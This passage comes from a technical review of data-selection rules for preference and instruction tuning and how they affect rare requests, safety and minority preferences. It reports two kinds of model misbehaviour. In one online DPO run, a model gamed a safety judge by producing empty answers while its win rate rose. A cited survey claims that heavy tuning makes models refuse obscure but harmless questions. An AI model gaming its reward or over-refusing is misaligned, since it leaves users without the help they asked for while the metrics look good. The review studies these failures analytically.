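They argue that choosing pairs with large gaps helps because label noise makes a reward model's learned weights too small. If the labels were completely random, the best weights would be zero. Noise is less likely to reverse a label when one response is much better than the other, so choosing such pairs counteracts the shrinkage. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, where filtering for large differences produced better-calibrated reward models.

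When Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate was 17.3% with the full dataset, 12.3% with a random tenth and 19.5% with the tenth their rule selected. Training on a random tenth instead of the full dataset therefore lowered the win rate by 5 points, while using the rule to select the tenth raised it by about 7 points over random selection.

Large gaps from a single scorer were less reliable. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, the 2,000 pairs with the largest implicit gaps gave a win rate of 30.8%, compared with 46.5% for random pairs and 83.3% for the combined rule. On conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, selecting pairs with the outside reward model's largest gaps did slightly worse than random selection (82.3% compared with 84.3%). Deng and colleagues attribute this to preferences unlike those in the reward model's training data.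 Rare requests within a dataset could cause the same problem. If neither scorer can evaluate COBOL, a pair may get two small gaps even though only one of its answers compiles. Requiring two scorers to agree protects against noise but not against weaknesses they share. Filtering by agreement among annotators could also remove pairs on which people have good reason to differ.

Two of their models, trained with a very low drift penalty ($\beta=0.01$) on 6,000 large-gap pairs, answered most questions normally but also sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text. The training loss did not predict these failures, but in this case they did show up in the average, with win rates falling by more than 10 points.

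### Keeping the smallest gaps

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) selects from the opposite end of the ranking, keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps, computed with a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B. If both methods used the same model to score pairs, all of these pairs would be in the half that Selective DPO discards.

Qi and colleagues base their argument on how strongly each pair affects training. In the DPO gradient, a pair's weight is proportional to $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap. This factor is 0.5 when the gap is zero but only 0.05 when it is 3, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect on training. However, the factor keeps rising as the gap becomes negative and reaches 0.95 at −3. They say that negative gaps are undesirable, and their argument assumes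 data without them. Yet their rule sorts gaps by numerical value, so it selects the most negative ones first. If more than a tenth of a dataset's gaps are negative, every pair in the subset has a label that the scoring model would reverse.

In tests on four datasets, language models trained with DPO on the selected tenth had length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 about 1 point higher than models trained on a random tenth. Compared with training on the full dataset, training on the selected tenth raised win rates by 0 to 2.4 points. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a difference of 1 point could easily be noise.

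The results for reward models are more useful here because Qi and colleagues reported them by category and included both necessary comparisons. They used RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The table splits the change in accuracy into a loss from having fewer labels and a further loss from the rule, both in percentage points, with negative values indicating gains.

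| Dataset | Reasoning: fewer labels | Reasoning: rule | Safety: fewer labels | Safety: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 | −3.6 |
| Skywork | 20.1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | −6.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.7 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −2.5 |
| RLHFlow | 1.7 | 5.7 | 1.7 | −3.1 |

On Skywork, reasoning accuracy fell by 22 points while overall accuracy fell by 2. Reasoning accuracy fell almost as much with a random tenth of the data, so the rule itself caused little of that loss. On RLHFlow, the rule caused most of the 7-point loss in reasoning, while overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Safety accuracy was higher than with the full dataset in all four cases, so the rule seems to have traded reasoning accuracy for safety accuracy.

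Subset size also mattered. On SHP, a collection of human preferences, keeping 5% of the pairs instead of 10% lowered safety accuracy from 80.6% to 61.8%, while reasoning accuracy fell by less than 1 point. The drop may resemble what happened to image classifiers trained on very small sets of difficult examples. Qi and colleagues describe the selected pairs by length and overlap with other methods' choices, but not by topic, so it is unclear which pairs helped with safety or were missing for reasoning.

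They also report beating Selective DPO, but the comparison is weak evidence about the method Gao and colleagues published. They describe it as choosing pairs with large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which is not the published rule, and they kept 10% of the data, while Gao and colleagues kept half.

### Keeping the middle

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, started from a different question: how much does training on one pair help with other pairs? The influence function estimates this without retraining the model. In the simplified form they use, the influence of pair $d$ is

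$$I(d)=v\cdot g_d,$$

where $g_d$ is the gradient of the DPO loss on that pair and $v$ is the average gradient over a validation set. If the two point in similar directions, a training step on $d$ should also reduce the average validation loss.

To find out which influence values are best, Zhang and colleagues divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into low, middle and high thirds and continued training two small models on each third. With the lowest third, the loss on 300 test pairs rose. With the highest third, it fell at first and then rose, because the models widened the gaps on a few pairs while doing worse on many others. Only the middle third steadily improved performance. They call a rule that excludes the highest and lowest values a truncated influence function.

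Computing influence for those 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours for a 1-billion-parameter model, so the researchers developed a substitute that takes 5 minutes. It keeps a pair only if two measures are both in their middle ranges: the implicit gap, and how much lower the pair's loss is for a model trained on the validation set. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B trained on the selected 64% of pairs beat the model it started from 87.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% when trained on the full dataset and 75.9% when trained on a random 64%. A model trained only on the discarded pairs still won 61.2% of the time.

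For rare requests, the difficulty is that $v$ is an average. If a kind of request makes up a share $w$ of the validation set, the influence splits into

$$I(d)=w\,(v_{\text{rare}}\cdot g_d)+(1-w)\,(v_{\text{common}}\cdot g_d).$$

Suppose COBOL makes up 2% of the validation set, and a COBOL pair helps a lot with other COBOL questions, with a product of 1, but slightly hurts everything else, with a product of −0.1. The pair's influence is 0.02 − 0.098 = −0.078, so the rule would treat it as harmful. COBOL would have to make up more than 9% of the validation set for the influence to be positive. Zhang and colleagues drew their validation set from the same dataset as the training pairs, so requests that were rare in one would usually be rare in the other. Their 300 test pairs would include only about three examples of a request that occurs once in 100 pairs, too few to show whether the lowest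 third contained anything needed for such requests.

### Good answers that are hard to tell apart

The rules so far need labels for the whole dataset. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that a team could apply before buying labels. The rule scores every candidate response to a prompt, using an AI judge, a reward model or similarity to an answer from GPT-4o, then computes the mean and variance of the prompt's scores. It discards the third of prompts with the highest variance, then keeps the half of the remaining prompts with the higher mean scores, which leaves 33% of the data.

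Lee and colleagues estimate that scoring a sample against a reference answer costs about $0.005 and a human label costs $0.67. For 60,000 prompts, scoring would cost $300 and labeling a third of them would cost $13,400, compared with $40,200 for labeling them all. But their experiments used the datasets' existing labels.

The results depended on the training method. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't use a reference model, Llama-3-8B had an AlpacaEval win rate of 25.2% after training on the selected third, 17.5% after training on the full dataset and 4.9% after training on a random third. With DPO, the win rates were 17.7%, 18.2% and 13.5%, in the same order. For Mistral-7B with DPO, all three were between 6.6% and 6.9%.

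When a prompt has two responses, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap between their scores, so the third that Lee and colleagues discard first contains the pairs with the largest gaps. Those are the pairs Deng and colleagues look for, and some may matter for safety. If one response to a dangerous request is a refusal and the other gives instructions, a scoring method that accounts for safety will give them very different scores, and Lee and colleagues' rule will probably discard the prompt.

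The second cut removes prompts for which all the responses are poor. These may include rare requests that the models generating the responses could not handle. Quality filters for instruction data carry the same risk. Some evidence suggests that removing such prompts improves average performance. *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks prompts by the mean reward of a model's own answers. Training on the lowest-scoring quarter gave worse results than training on an equal number of other prompts, and adding that quarter to the rest brought no gain. But the model may handle some of those prompts poorly because they are rare, and leaving them out removes a chance to improve.

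### Why opposite rules report gains

Part of the explanation is that the rules don't all measure the same thing. Deng and colleagues found almost no correlation between implicit gaps and gaps from an outside reward model, although the implicit gaps from two models of different sizes agreed closely. A pair that is easy by one score may be hard by another, so a rule that selects easy pairs and a rule that selects hard ones could still choose some of the same pairs.

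Many different filters may also help because preference data are so noisy. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of preference data is noisy. If 30% of labels are wrong and a rule discards half of the pairs, including two-thirds of the wrong ones, the error rate falls to 20%. This could explain gains from selecting pairs with large gaps or medium influence, but not gains from selecting those with the smallest gaps, where wrong labels should be more common.

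In some experiments, training on a random subset worked better than training on the full dataset. Deng and colleagues got a win rate of 82.9% with 2,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback and 81.0% with the full dataset. In Qi and colleagues' experiment on Skywork, a random tenth of the data beat the full dataset by 1.5 points. When a selection rule beats full-data training in such a setting, the gain may come from using less data rather than from the rule's choice of pairs.

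Results still conflict on whether choosing the pairs with the most negative implicit gaps is worse than choosing at random. Deng and colleagues trained on the 2,000 such pairs in UltraFeedback and got a win rate of 37.0%, compared with 82.9% for random pairs. Qi and colleagues' rule starts with the most negative gaps in the same dataset, yet it did slightly better than random selection. The studies used different scoring models, trained different models and kept different amounts of data, so the results don't show which difference matters.

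Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of difficulty in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* by assuming an oracle reward model, whose scores are correct by definition. Pairs with large score gaps consistently gave better results than pairs with small ones, both for reward models and for language models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. The advantage was greatest for smaller models and persisted when the researchers added noise to the scores. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often gave results as good as or better than training on the full dataset.

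This supports both Gao and colleagues and Deng and colleagues on average performance, but it doesn't settle what happens to rare requests. An oracle would give a large gap to a COBOL pair in which only one answer compiles. A real scorer that doesn't know COBOL might give that pair a small gap, and a rule that keeps pairs with large gaps would then discard it because it was hard to score. To show how often that happens, the experiment would have to compare the oracle with real scorers on rare requests.

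### Choosing pairs during training

Oh and colleagues studied selection in online DPO, where the model generates new responses during training and a judge labels pairs of them. Their active method first chose the prompts on which the model's output was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest implicit gaps in either direction.

Neither this active selection method nor random selection was consistently better. In the harmlessness experiments with a strong reward model as the judge, random selection had a higher win rate for Llama-3.2-3B (77.1% compared with 72.7%), and the two methods were within a point for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection had a higher win rate for all three models, by 19 points for Qwen3-1.7B, but active selection did slightly better on general benchmarks.

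The choice of judge had more serious effects. Oh and colleagues describe models that, with a weak reward model as the judge, had win rates above 0.9 but lost more than 10 points of benchmark accuracy. None of their three-run averages show both. Qwen3-1.7B with random selection came closest, with a win rate of 0.98 and a loss of 5.3 points. Llama-3.2-3B averaged a larger loss, 11.5 points, but a win rate of only 0.74.

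A single run with Gemma-2B shows more clearly how a win rate can mislead. The judge was a reward model built for safety. Gemma's answers to 16 test prompts got shorter during training, and after 500 steps all 16 were empty. Empty answers are harmless but useless to users, yet the win rate had risen from 0.50 to over 0.70.

Active selection helped most where random selection sometimes led to such collapses. The main example was Gemma-2B, with both the safety judge and the weak judge. With the weak judge, it lost an average of 12.4 points under random selection and 0.4 under active selection. Llama-3.2-3B lost 11.5 and 0.9 points with the same judge. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each setting had only three random runs, and their results varied widely. The losses also affected general ability, not only rare cases.

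### What each study tested

| Study | Training data | Pairs kept | Random baseline | Results reported separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | UltraFeedback, Argilla | Easiest 50–60% | Not in the benchmark comparison | Six ability tests, including mathematics |
| Deng and colleagues | Summaries, conversations, UltraFeedback | 2,000 or 6,000 with the largest gaps | Yes | Each dataset |
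| Qi and colleagues | SHP, Skywork, UltraFeedback, RLHFlow | Smallest 10% of gaps | Yes | Chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, for reward models |
| Zhang and colleagues | UltraFeedback | Middle 50–64% | Yes | Each chat benchmark |
| Lee and colleagues | UltraFeedback, Preference-Dissection | 33% with high quality and low variance | Yes | Each chat benchmark |
| Oh and colleagues | Conversations, UltraFeedback | Active selection with a fixed label budget | Yes | Helpfulness, harmlessness, general ability |

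The main results in these studies don't include scores for kinds of request that are rare in the training data or for different groups of users. Gao and colleagues' mathematics scores and Qi and colleagues' reasoning scores come closest to measuring rare requests, but mathematics is a common use of language models, so the drops in these scores only suggest what might happen to rarer skills.

Safety has somewhat better coverage. Oh and colleagues trained and judged models specifically for harmlessness, but reported only one win rate for it. Qi and colleagues' safety scores measure how well reward models judge responses, not how language models behave after training. RewardBench's safety category also combines dangerous requests with harmless ones that look dangerous, so a reward model's safety score could stay the same while the model got better at favoring refusals and worse at recognizing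 over-refusal.

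## Rare kinds of request

Research on instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, has more results for particular kinds of request than research on preference pairs. Researchers often test the effect of instruction tuning on code, mathematics and factual knowledge separately. Each training example is a prompt with a single answer, but the methods for discarding examples resemble those for preference pairs.

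### A quality filter that removed code

In *AlpaGasus*, an early example, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) filtered Alpaca, a dataset of 52,002 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model. They had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. Then they trained Meta's open LLaMA models separately on the full and the filtered data. When three people compared the two 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts, the filtered-data model won 63 times, lost 33 and tied 64.

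Only 718 examples in Alpaca, or 1.4%, mentioned Python, Java, C++ or C#, and the filter kept 85 of them. It removed 88.2% of these programming examples, compared with 82.3% of the whole dataset. A random subset of the same size, 9,229 examples, would have kept about 127, so most of the reduction came from the size of the cut. The other 42 were lost because of which examples the filter selected, and that is too many to be due to chance. The filter selected examples by the quality of their answers, regardless of how common each kind of request was, so the most likely explanation is that the older model that wrote the answers made more mistakes in code than in prose. The same thing could happen to any rare kind of request that the model writing the answers handles badly.

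Chen and colleagues then used GPT-4 to compare the 7-billion-parameter models on 218 test prompts covering 29 skills. The filtered-data model was as good or better on 22 skills and showed no advantage on the other seven, which included writing code. They attribute the weak coding to the missing examples. But the test set averaged fewer than eight prompts per skill, so a few unlucky answers could produce the same pattern.

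Standard benchmarks give a different picture. These are the scores for the 7-billion-parameter models:

| Benchmark | Full dataset | Random 9,229 | Filtered 9,229 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing code) | 11.69 | 11.59 | 12.20 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 40.86 | 36.93 | 38.78 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 33.01 | 31.89 | 33.76 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 25.87 | 25.88 | 26.03 |

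The coding score on HumanEval did not fall, but the test is a poor way to detect damage here because none of the three models could solve many more than 20 of its 164 problems. Each problem is worth 0.6 points, and the models differ by about one problem. The score on MMLU, which tests knowledge, fell by 2.1 points. Using fewer examples lowered it by 3.9 points, and choosing them with the filter instead of at random recovered 1.9. The larger models showed the same pattern.

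On Dolly, a dataset with human-written answers, filtering lowered the smaller model's MMLU score by 0.4 points and raised the larger model's by 0.8. So the kind of example the filter removed most heavily did not reliably predict which ability would decline.

### Data that never covered the task

A model can also fail on a kind of request because its training data covered that kind poorly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on tens of thousands of ChatGPT's conversations and answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

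More targeted tests gave much less favorable results. Training on these conversations did not improve the models' scores on MMLU, HumanEval or the factual knowledge test Natural Questions, and sometimes lowered them. Adding more of the same data didn't help. But training a model on about 6,000 examples written to resemble Natural Questions greatly improved its score on that test.

The raters may have missed the problem because the models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style. One answer about reinforcement learning had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but its content was completely wrong. The human evaluation also left out coding and non-English prompts because crowdworkers could not judge them reliably, so the 70% figure could not reflect any failures on those requests.

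This is a case of narrow coverage and provides little evidence about pruning. Even Gudibande and colleagues' largest dataset failed to teach factual knowledge well, so $T_{\text{full}}$ was already low. They did not remove useful examples from a dataset that had taught it well.

### Rules that fail to beat random subsets

AlpaGasus beat a random subset of the same size, but Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, found that such gains often disappear in other settings. They compared four selection rules with random selection in more than 60 configurations, using LLaMA-7B, four instruction datasets and subsets of various sizes. One rule was the AlpaGasus filter. Another kept the longest answers, a third kept the examples that were most difficult for a partly trained model, and the fourth combined quality scores with a check for similarity to examples already chosen.

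Only the last of these, DEITA, consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval, and its lead shrank as the subset grew. Choosing difficult examples worked best with 5,000 examples from Dolly and worst with 10,000. A developer who had tested the rules on the smaller subset would have picked the wrong one for the larger. (The researchers used 300 AlpacaEval prompts, which gives a standard error of almost 3 points near a 50% win rate, so noise may explain some of these reversals.)

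The choice of benchmark mattered as much. Random selection was clearly the worst method on MMLU but competitive when the researchers averaged over a wider set of tasks. IFEval checks whether a model obeys explicit requirements such as a word limit. Its scores were only weakly related to AlpacaEval win rates with small subsets, and the relationship was close to negative with larger ones. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognize which answer follows an instruction, the full dataset beat both random and selected subsets. The loss there came from having fewer examples, and none of the selection rules prevented it.

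Diddee and Ippolito didn't sort requests by frequency. But if a rule's ranking changes between two tests of common abilities, a good result on either test is weak evidence about how the model will handle rare requests, such as those involving COBOL.

Selecting data can also cost more than it saves. For Alpaca, choosing difficult examples cost about $111 in computing, while training on the entire dataset cost about $16.

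### Influence scores that favor some abilities

A selection rule can underrepresent an ability even when its designers include that ability in the target. LESS, a method from 2024, estimates how much each training example would help with a set of validation questions by comparing gradients, as the influence functions for preference pairs do. It averages each example's estimates over the questions in each task and uses the highest average as the example's score. It then keeps the examples with the highest scores.

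*Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that influence scores for different tasks are not on the same scale. The researchers applied LESS to UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems, using equal numbers of validation questions from seven tests. Average influence was highest for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although the dataset was not designed to teach that. LESS therefore chose many examples for their apparent value to MMLU, but in most cases the model's MMLU score was no better than with random selection. With 10% of the data, its score on the reasoning test BBH was 3 points lower than with random selection.

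Answer length may partly explain this. In six of the seven tests, shorter answers went with higher average influence, and MMLU's answers are the shortest. But the researchers found no such pattern among questions within a test, so length can't be the whole explanation.

Their correction, called BIDS, has two steps. If $A_{ij}$ is the influence of training example $i$ on validation question $j$, the first step puts all questions on the same scale:

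$$\tilde A_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the influence scores for question $j$. The second step builds the subset one example at a time, always adding the example with the largest value of

$$\max_j\left(\tilde A_{ij}-\bar A_j\right),$$

where $\bar A_j$ is the average influence on question $j$ of the examples chosen so far. If the subset does little for some question, $\bar A_j$ is low and examples that help with that question move up the ranking.

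These are the results for Llama-3-8B after one pass through the data:

| Test | Full dataset | Random 15% | LESS 15% | BIDS 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 52.6 | 48.7 | 46.5 | 49.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 53.6 | 51.9 | 51.0 | 50.7 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 65.5 | 65.2 | 63.2 | 63.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 64.1 | 65.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| GSM-Plus (mathematics) | 47.2 | 45.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 24.9 | 26.2 |
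| IFEval (explicit requirements) | 17.5 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 22.6 |
| Average | 46.9 | 45.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 |

Fewer examples lowered the scores for code and mathematics by 2 to 4 points and barely affected reasoning. BIDS recovered some of the loss in mathematics but scored 1.5 points lower than random selection on reasoning. BIDS had the higher average only because of IFEval, since random selection was slightly better over the other six tests. With 5% or 10% of the data, BIDS had a clearer lead, though IFEval still contributed the largest part of it.

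BIDS averaged 47.1 after four passes through its 15% subset, compared with 46.7 for four passes through the full dataset. The BIDS model scored more than 5 points higher on reasoning and explicit requirements but more than 5 points lower on MATH, so a developer who wanted a mathematics tutor would be better off with the full dataset. Without a random subset trained for four passes, we can't tell how much of the mathematics loss came from the size of the subset.

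Another method in the comparison chose the training examples whose internal representations were most similar to those of the validation questions. Its trade-off was sharper. With 5% of the data, it scored 2 to 4 points above random selection on the two coding tests but 5 to 7 points below it on the two mathematics tests.

BIDS can help with rare requests because a single validation question can affect which examples it selects. In the earlier influence calculation, a COBOL pair received a negative score because COBOL made up only 2% of the validation set. Under BIDS, the same pair could rank near the top if it helped with one COBOL question that the subset covered poorly. However, one badly written validation question can also lead BIDS to select useless examples. More importantly, someone has to think of including COBOL in the validation set.

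*Towards Efficient Threat Intelligence Instruction Tuning* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) is more recent work with the same aim and limit. It selects data for analyzing cyberattacks by matching the gradients of candidate examples to those of a whole set of target tasks. Each target example must receive its share of the match, which makes the method less likely to select data for only the most common skill, but a skill with no target example receives no share.

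### Forgetting during preference training

The models in the studies above mostly started with little or no instruction tuning, so they had a lot to learn from the examples. But developers often apply preference training to a model that can already write code and solve problems, and the training may damage those abilities. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. Oh and colleagues saw large losses in some of their online DPO runs.

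*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* measures the tax for different subsets of preference pairs and proposes a selection rule, BALIGN, to reduce it. The rule gives each pair three risk scores:

- **Margin.** The score grows with the difference between the average log-probabilities per token that the starting model gives to the two responses. If the model already strongly favors the preferred response, it has little to learn from the pair. If it strongly favors the other one, learning the label may require large changes.
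- **Length.** The score grows with the difference in length between the responses, because a long response adds more terms to the gradient and can outweigh the difference in quality.
- **Similarity.** The score is higher when the prompt and preferred response share more distinctive words with a collection of general test questions.

BALIGN rescales the three scores to between 0 and 1, adds them (with an adjustable weight on similarity), and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals. The margin score makes sense for DPO in particular, because every pair starts training with the same weight, even one the model already gets right.

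To test the scores separately, the researchers divided conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness into fifths by each score and trained a model on each fifth. Training on the fifth with the lowest margin risk reduced the average of five general benchmarks by 0.1 points, while training on the fifth with the highest risk reduced it by 3.5. For length, the corresponding losses were 0.4 and 2.2 points. Similarity had little effect on forgetting, but it did affect preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs for which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability. Preference accuracy rose by 3.8 points with the least similar fifth and 1.7 with the most similar.

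They then compared complete methods, each of which kept 5% of the pairs. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on helpfulness.

| Training data | Explicit requirements (IFEval) | Code (HumanEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average of five benchmarks | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 80.6 | 66.5 | 84.9 | 76.9 | 61.6 |
| Full dataset | 70.7 | 62.8 | 76.3 | 71.5 | 65.4 |
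| Random 5% | 80.2 | 59.2 | 83.2 | 74.8 | 64.8 |
| Selective DPO, 5% | 68.1 | 59.8 | 79.3 | 71.7 | 67.3 |
| Deng and colleagues' rule, 5% | 73.3 | 60.4 | 81.0 | 73.3 | 66.0 |
| BALIGN, 5% | 78.5 | 64.6 | 85.6 | 76.0 | 66.3 |

Here the full dataset did the most damage, lowering the benchmark average by 5.4 points. Training on a random 5% lowered it by only 2.1, so having fewer labels protected the model. The two rules designed for alignment alone gave up some of that protection. Selective DPO had the best preference accuracy in the table and the worst score for explicit requirements, 12 points below the random subset. A developer who chose a method by preference accuracy would have picked it. (Keeping 5% is a much harsher cut than Gao and colleagues recommend for this method.)

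BALIGN lost the fewest points in all four combinations of two models and two datasets, between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 0.7 to 2.1 for random selection. Individual scores are less dependable. Training on the random subset gave a coding score 3.7 points lower than training on the full dataset, a difference of six problems, but when the training was on harmlessness, the score was 4.9 points higher.

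The effect of a smaller dataset on an ability therefore depends partly on whether the model still has to learn that ability or is only at risk of forgetting it. Benchmarks such as HumanEval mainly test whether a model that could already code has forgotten how. They would not show whether it had learned a new preference, such as how a bank wants dates written in its COBOL programs. BALIGN might make such preferences harder to learn, because its similarity score penalizes pairs that share vocabulary with coding and mathematics tests. Discarding these pairs may leave the model's programming skill intact but remove the only labels about how users want the code to look.

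### Rare facts and less common languages

Alignment may also suppress rare knowledge regardless of the size of the dataset. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) argues that reward models learn mostly from common cases, so language models learn to avoid obscure questions or answer them in generic terms. It also states that heavy instruction tuning makes a model's confidence less accurate on rare facts and leads it to refuse obscure but harmless questions.

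The studies they cite support this only indirectly. One of them, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalization and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024), found that RLHF made a model's answers less varied but helped it handle unfamiliar inputs better than supervised fine-tuning did. A model that always phrases an answer the same way may still know the rare fact, and the second finding is some evidence against the survey's conclusion. For the claim about confidence and refusals, the survey cites a paper on reducing the alignment tax and another on training LLaMA with GPT-4's answers. Neither focuses on rare facts. The claim is plausible but still needs a direct test, which would sort factual questions by how often the facts appear in the pretraining text, then compare accuracy before alignment with accuracy after alignment on datasets of several sizes.

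Other evidence in the survey suggests that many rare failures come from pretraining. Badhe and colleagues describe a study in which open models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases, even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms. More preference labels would probably not supply that medical knowledge, so pruning labels would not explain its absence.

In languages with little text online, models follow instructions less well and more often give unsafe answers, according to *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which the survey cites. Alignment training in these languages brought very little improvement, while the same kind of training worked in languages with plenty of text. Shen and colleagues suspect that the bottleneck is in pretraining. If so, cutting the labels for these languages may do little harm, but only because the full set was not helping much.

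Selection rules could still treat these languages differently from English. Tokenizers, which split text into the units a model processes, often break words from less common languages into many small pieces. If a tokenizer uses three times as many tokens for Amharic as for English, translating a preference pair into Amharic triples the length difference between its responses. BALIGN's length score would then rate the translated pair as riskier, but its similarity score would rate it as less risky because the pair shares almost no words with English test questions. A team with multilingual data could find out which effect is stronger by counting how many pairs are kept in each language before training.

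## Users whose preferences are in the minority

Users who ask ordinary questions but want unusual answers can be poorly served for two reasons. Standard training combines everyone's labels into one reward, which favors the majority no matter how many labels there are. Cutting or filtering the labels may weaken the minority's influence further.

### One reward for everyone

Suppose 80% of raters prefer detailed answers, 20% prefer brief ones, and they all compare one answer of each kind. The Bradley-Terry model fits their labels best when

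$$\sigma(r_{\text{detailed}}-r_{\text{brief}})=0.8,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r_{\text{detailed}}-r_{\text{brief}}=\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx 1.39.$$

This result does not depend on the number of labels. A dataset a hundred times as large would give a more precise estimate of the gap, but the detailed answer would still score higher.

Training the language model can then widen the majority's lead. In the formula behind DPO, the best model multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the detailed one becomes $4^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the brief one. That is 4 to 1 with $\beta=1$, the same as the split among raters, and about a million to 1 with $\beta=0.1$. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but it pushes in the same direction. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*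 (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes this amplification of majority views as preference collapse.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups, which preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model agreed with the three groups' choices 56.2%, 41.2% and 40.3% of the time. Separate reward models for three clusters of preferences raised agreement to between 63.5% and 73.1%. This small simulation only illustrates how a shared reward can fail groups with incompatible preferences. The groups were equal in size, with 20 raters each, although the paper calls the best-served one the majority, and the single model's overall accuracy of 46.9% is worse than guessing between two answers.

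Some minority preferences never reach the dataset because no candidate answer expresses them. For example, if both candidate answers are long, a rater who wants a short one cannot show it, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not help. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that existing ways of collecting preferences cannot teach a model certain preferences. According to a summary of its evidence by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, the preferences of 21 leading models varied much less than those of 15,000 people in five countries.

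### What an agreement filter removes

Many teams have several people label each pair and then combine their votes. Suppose three raters from the population above label each of 10,000 pairs. The minority view wins a majority vote when two or three of them hold it, which has a probability of

$$3\times0.2^2\times0.8+0.2^3=0.104.$$

A stricter rule keeps only the pairs on which all three raters agree. All three hold the minority view with probability $0.2^3=0.008$ and the majority view with probability $0.8^3=0.512$. The minority view therefore determines the label on $0.008/0.520$, or 1.5%, of the pairs kept.

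| Labels used for training | Number | For the minority view | Minority share | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All individual labels | 30,000 | 6,000 | 20% | 1.39 |
| One random label per pair | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 1.39 |
| Majority votes | 10,000 | 1,040 | 10.4% | 2.15 |
| Random 52% of majority votes | 5,200 | 541 | 10.4% | 2.15 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 5,200 | 80 | 1.5% | 4.16 |

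Randomly cutting the majority-vote labels to 5,200 removes about 500 labels for the minority view but leaves its share of the labels unchanged. Requiring unanimity removes another 460 and reduces that share to almost zero. It also makes the fitted score gap three times as large as with individual labels, so the reward model scores detailed answers far higher even though one person in five doesn't prefer them. Where opinion is almost even, requiring unanimity can turn a close split into a clear preference, since a view held by 45% of people gets only 35% of the unanimous labels.

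Most datasets mix contested and uncontested pairs. If length matters in only one pair in ten and everyone agrees on the rest, the filter reduces the contested pairs from 10% to 5.5% of the data, and in nearly all of those that remain, the detailed answer is marked as preferred.

The public dataset HelpSteer2, in which three to five people score each response, has used such a filter. Its original release omitted examples with high disagreement and contained about 10,000 examples, according to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A developer who trains on that release inherits the filter, perhaps without knowing it.

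Replacing human labels with AI labels can have a similar effect. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation and describes a shift from people producing labels to people checking labels a model proposed. Checkers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree, so a minority view may disappear before anybody applies a filter.

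How much harm a filter adds depends on how the developer uses the labels. With a single reward and a small $\beta$, the full-data model would already write long answers almost every time, so $T_{\text{full}}$ is low for the minority because of pooling. A filter does more damage to methods that try to serve groups separately or to protect the worst-served group. For example, *PAFO* (2026) first trains a reward model on everyone's labels, which should teach it mostly the majority's preferences, and then continues training copies of it on each minority group's labels. In the example above, the filter would reduce the number of labels expressing the minority view from 6,000 to 80.

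### Taste, error and decisive reward models

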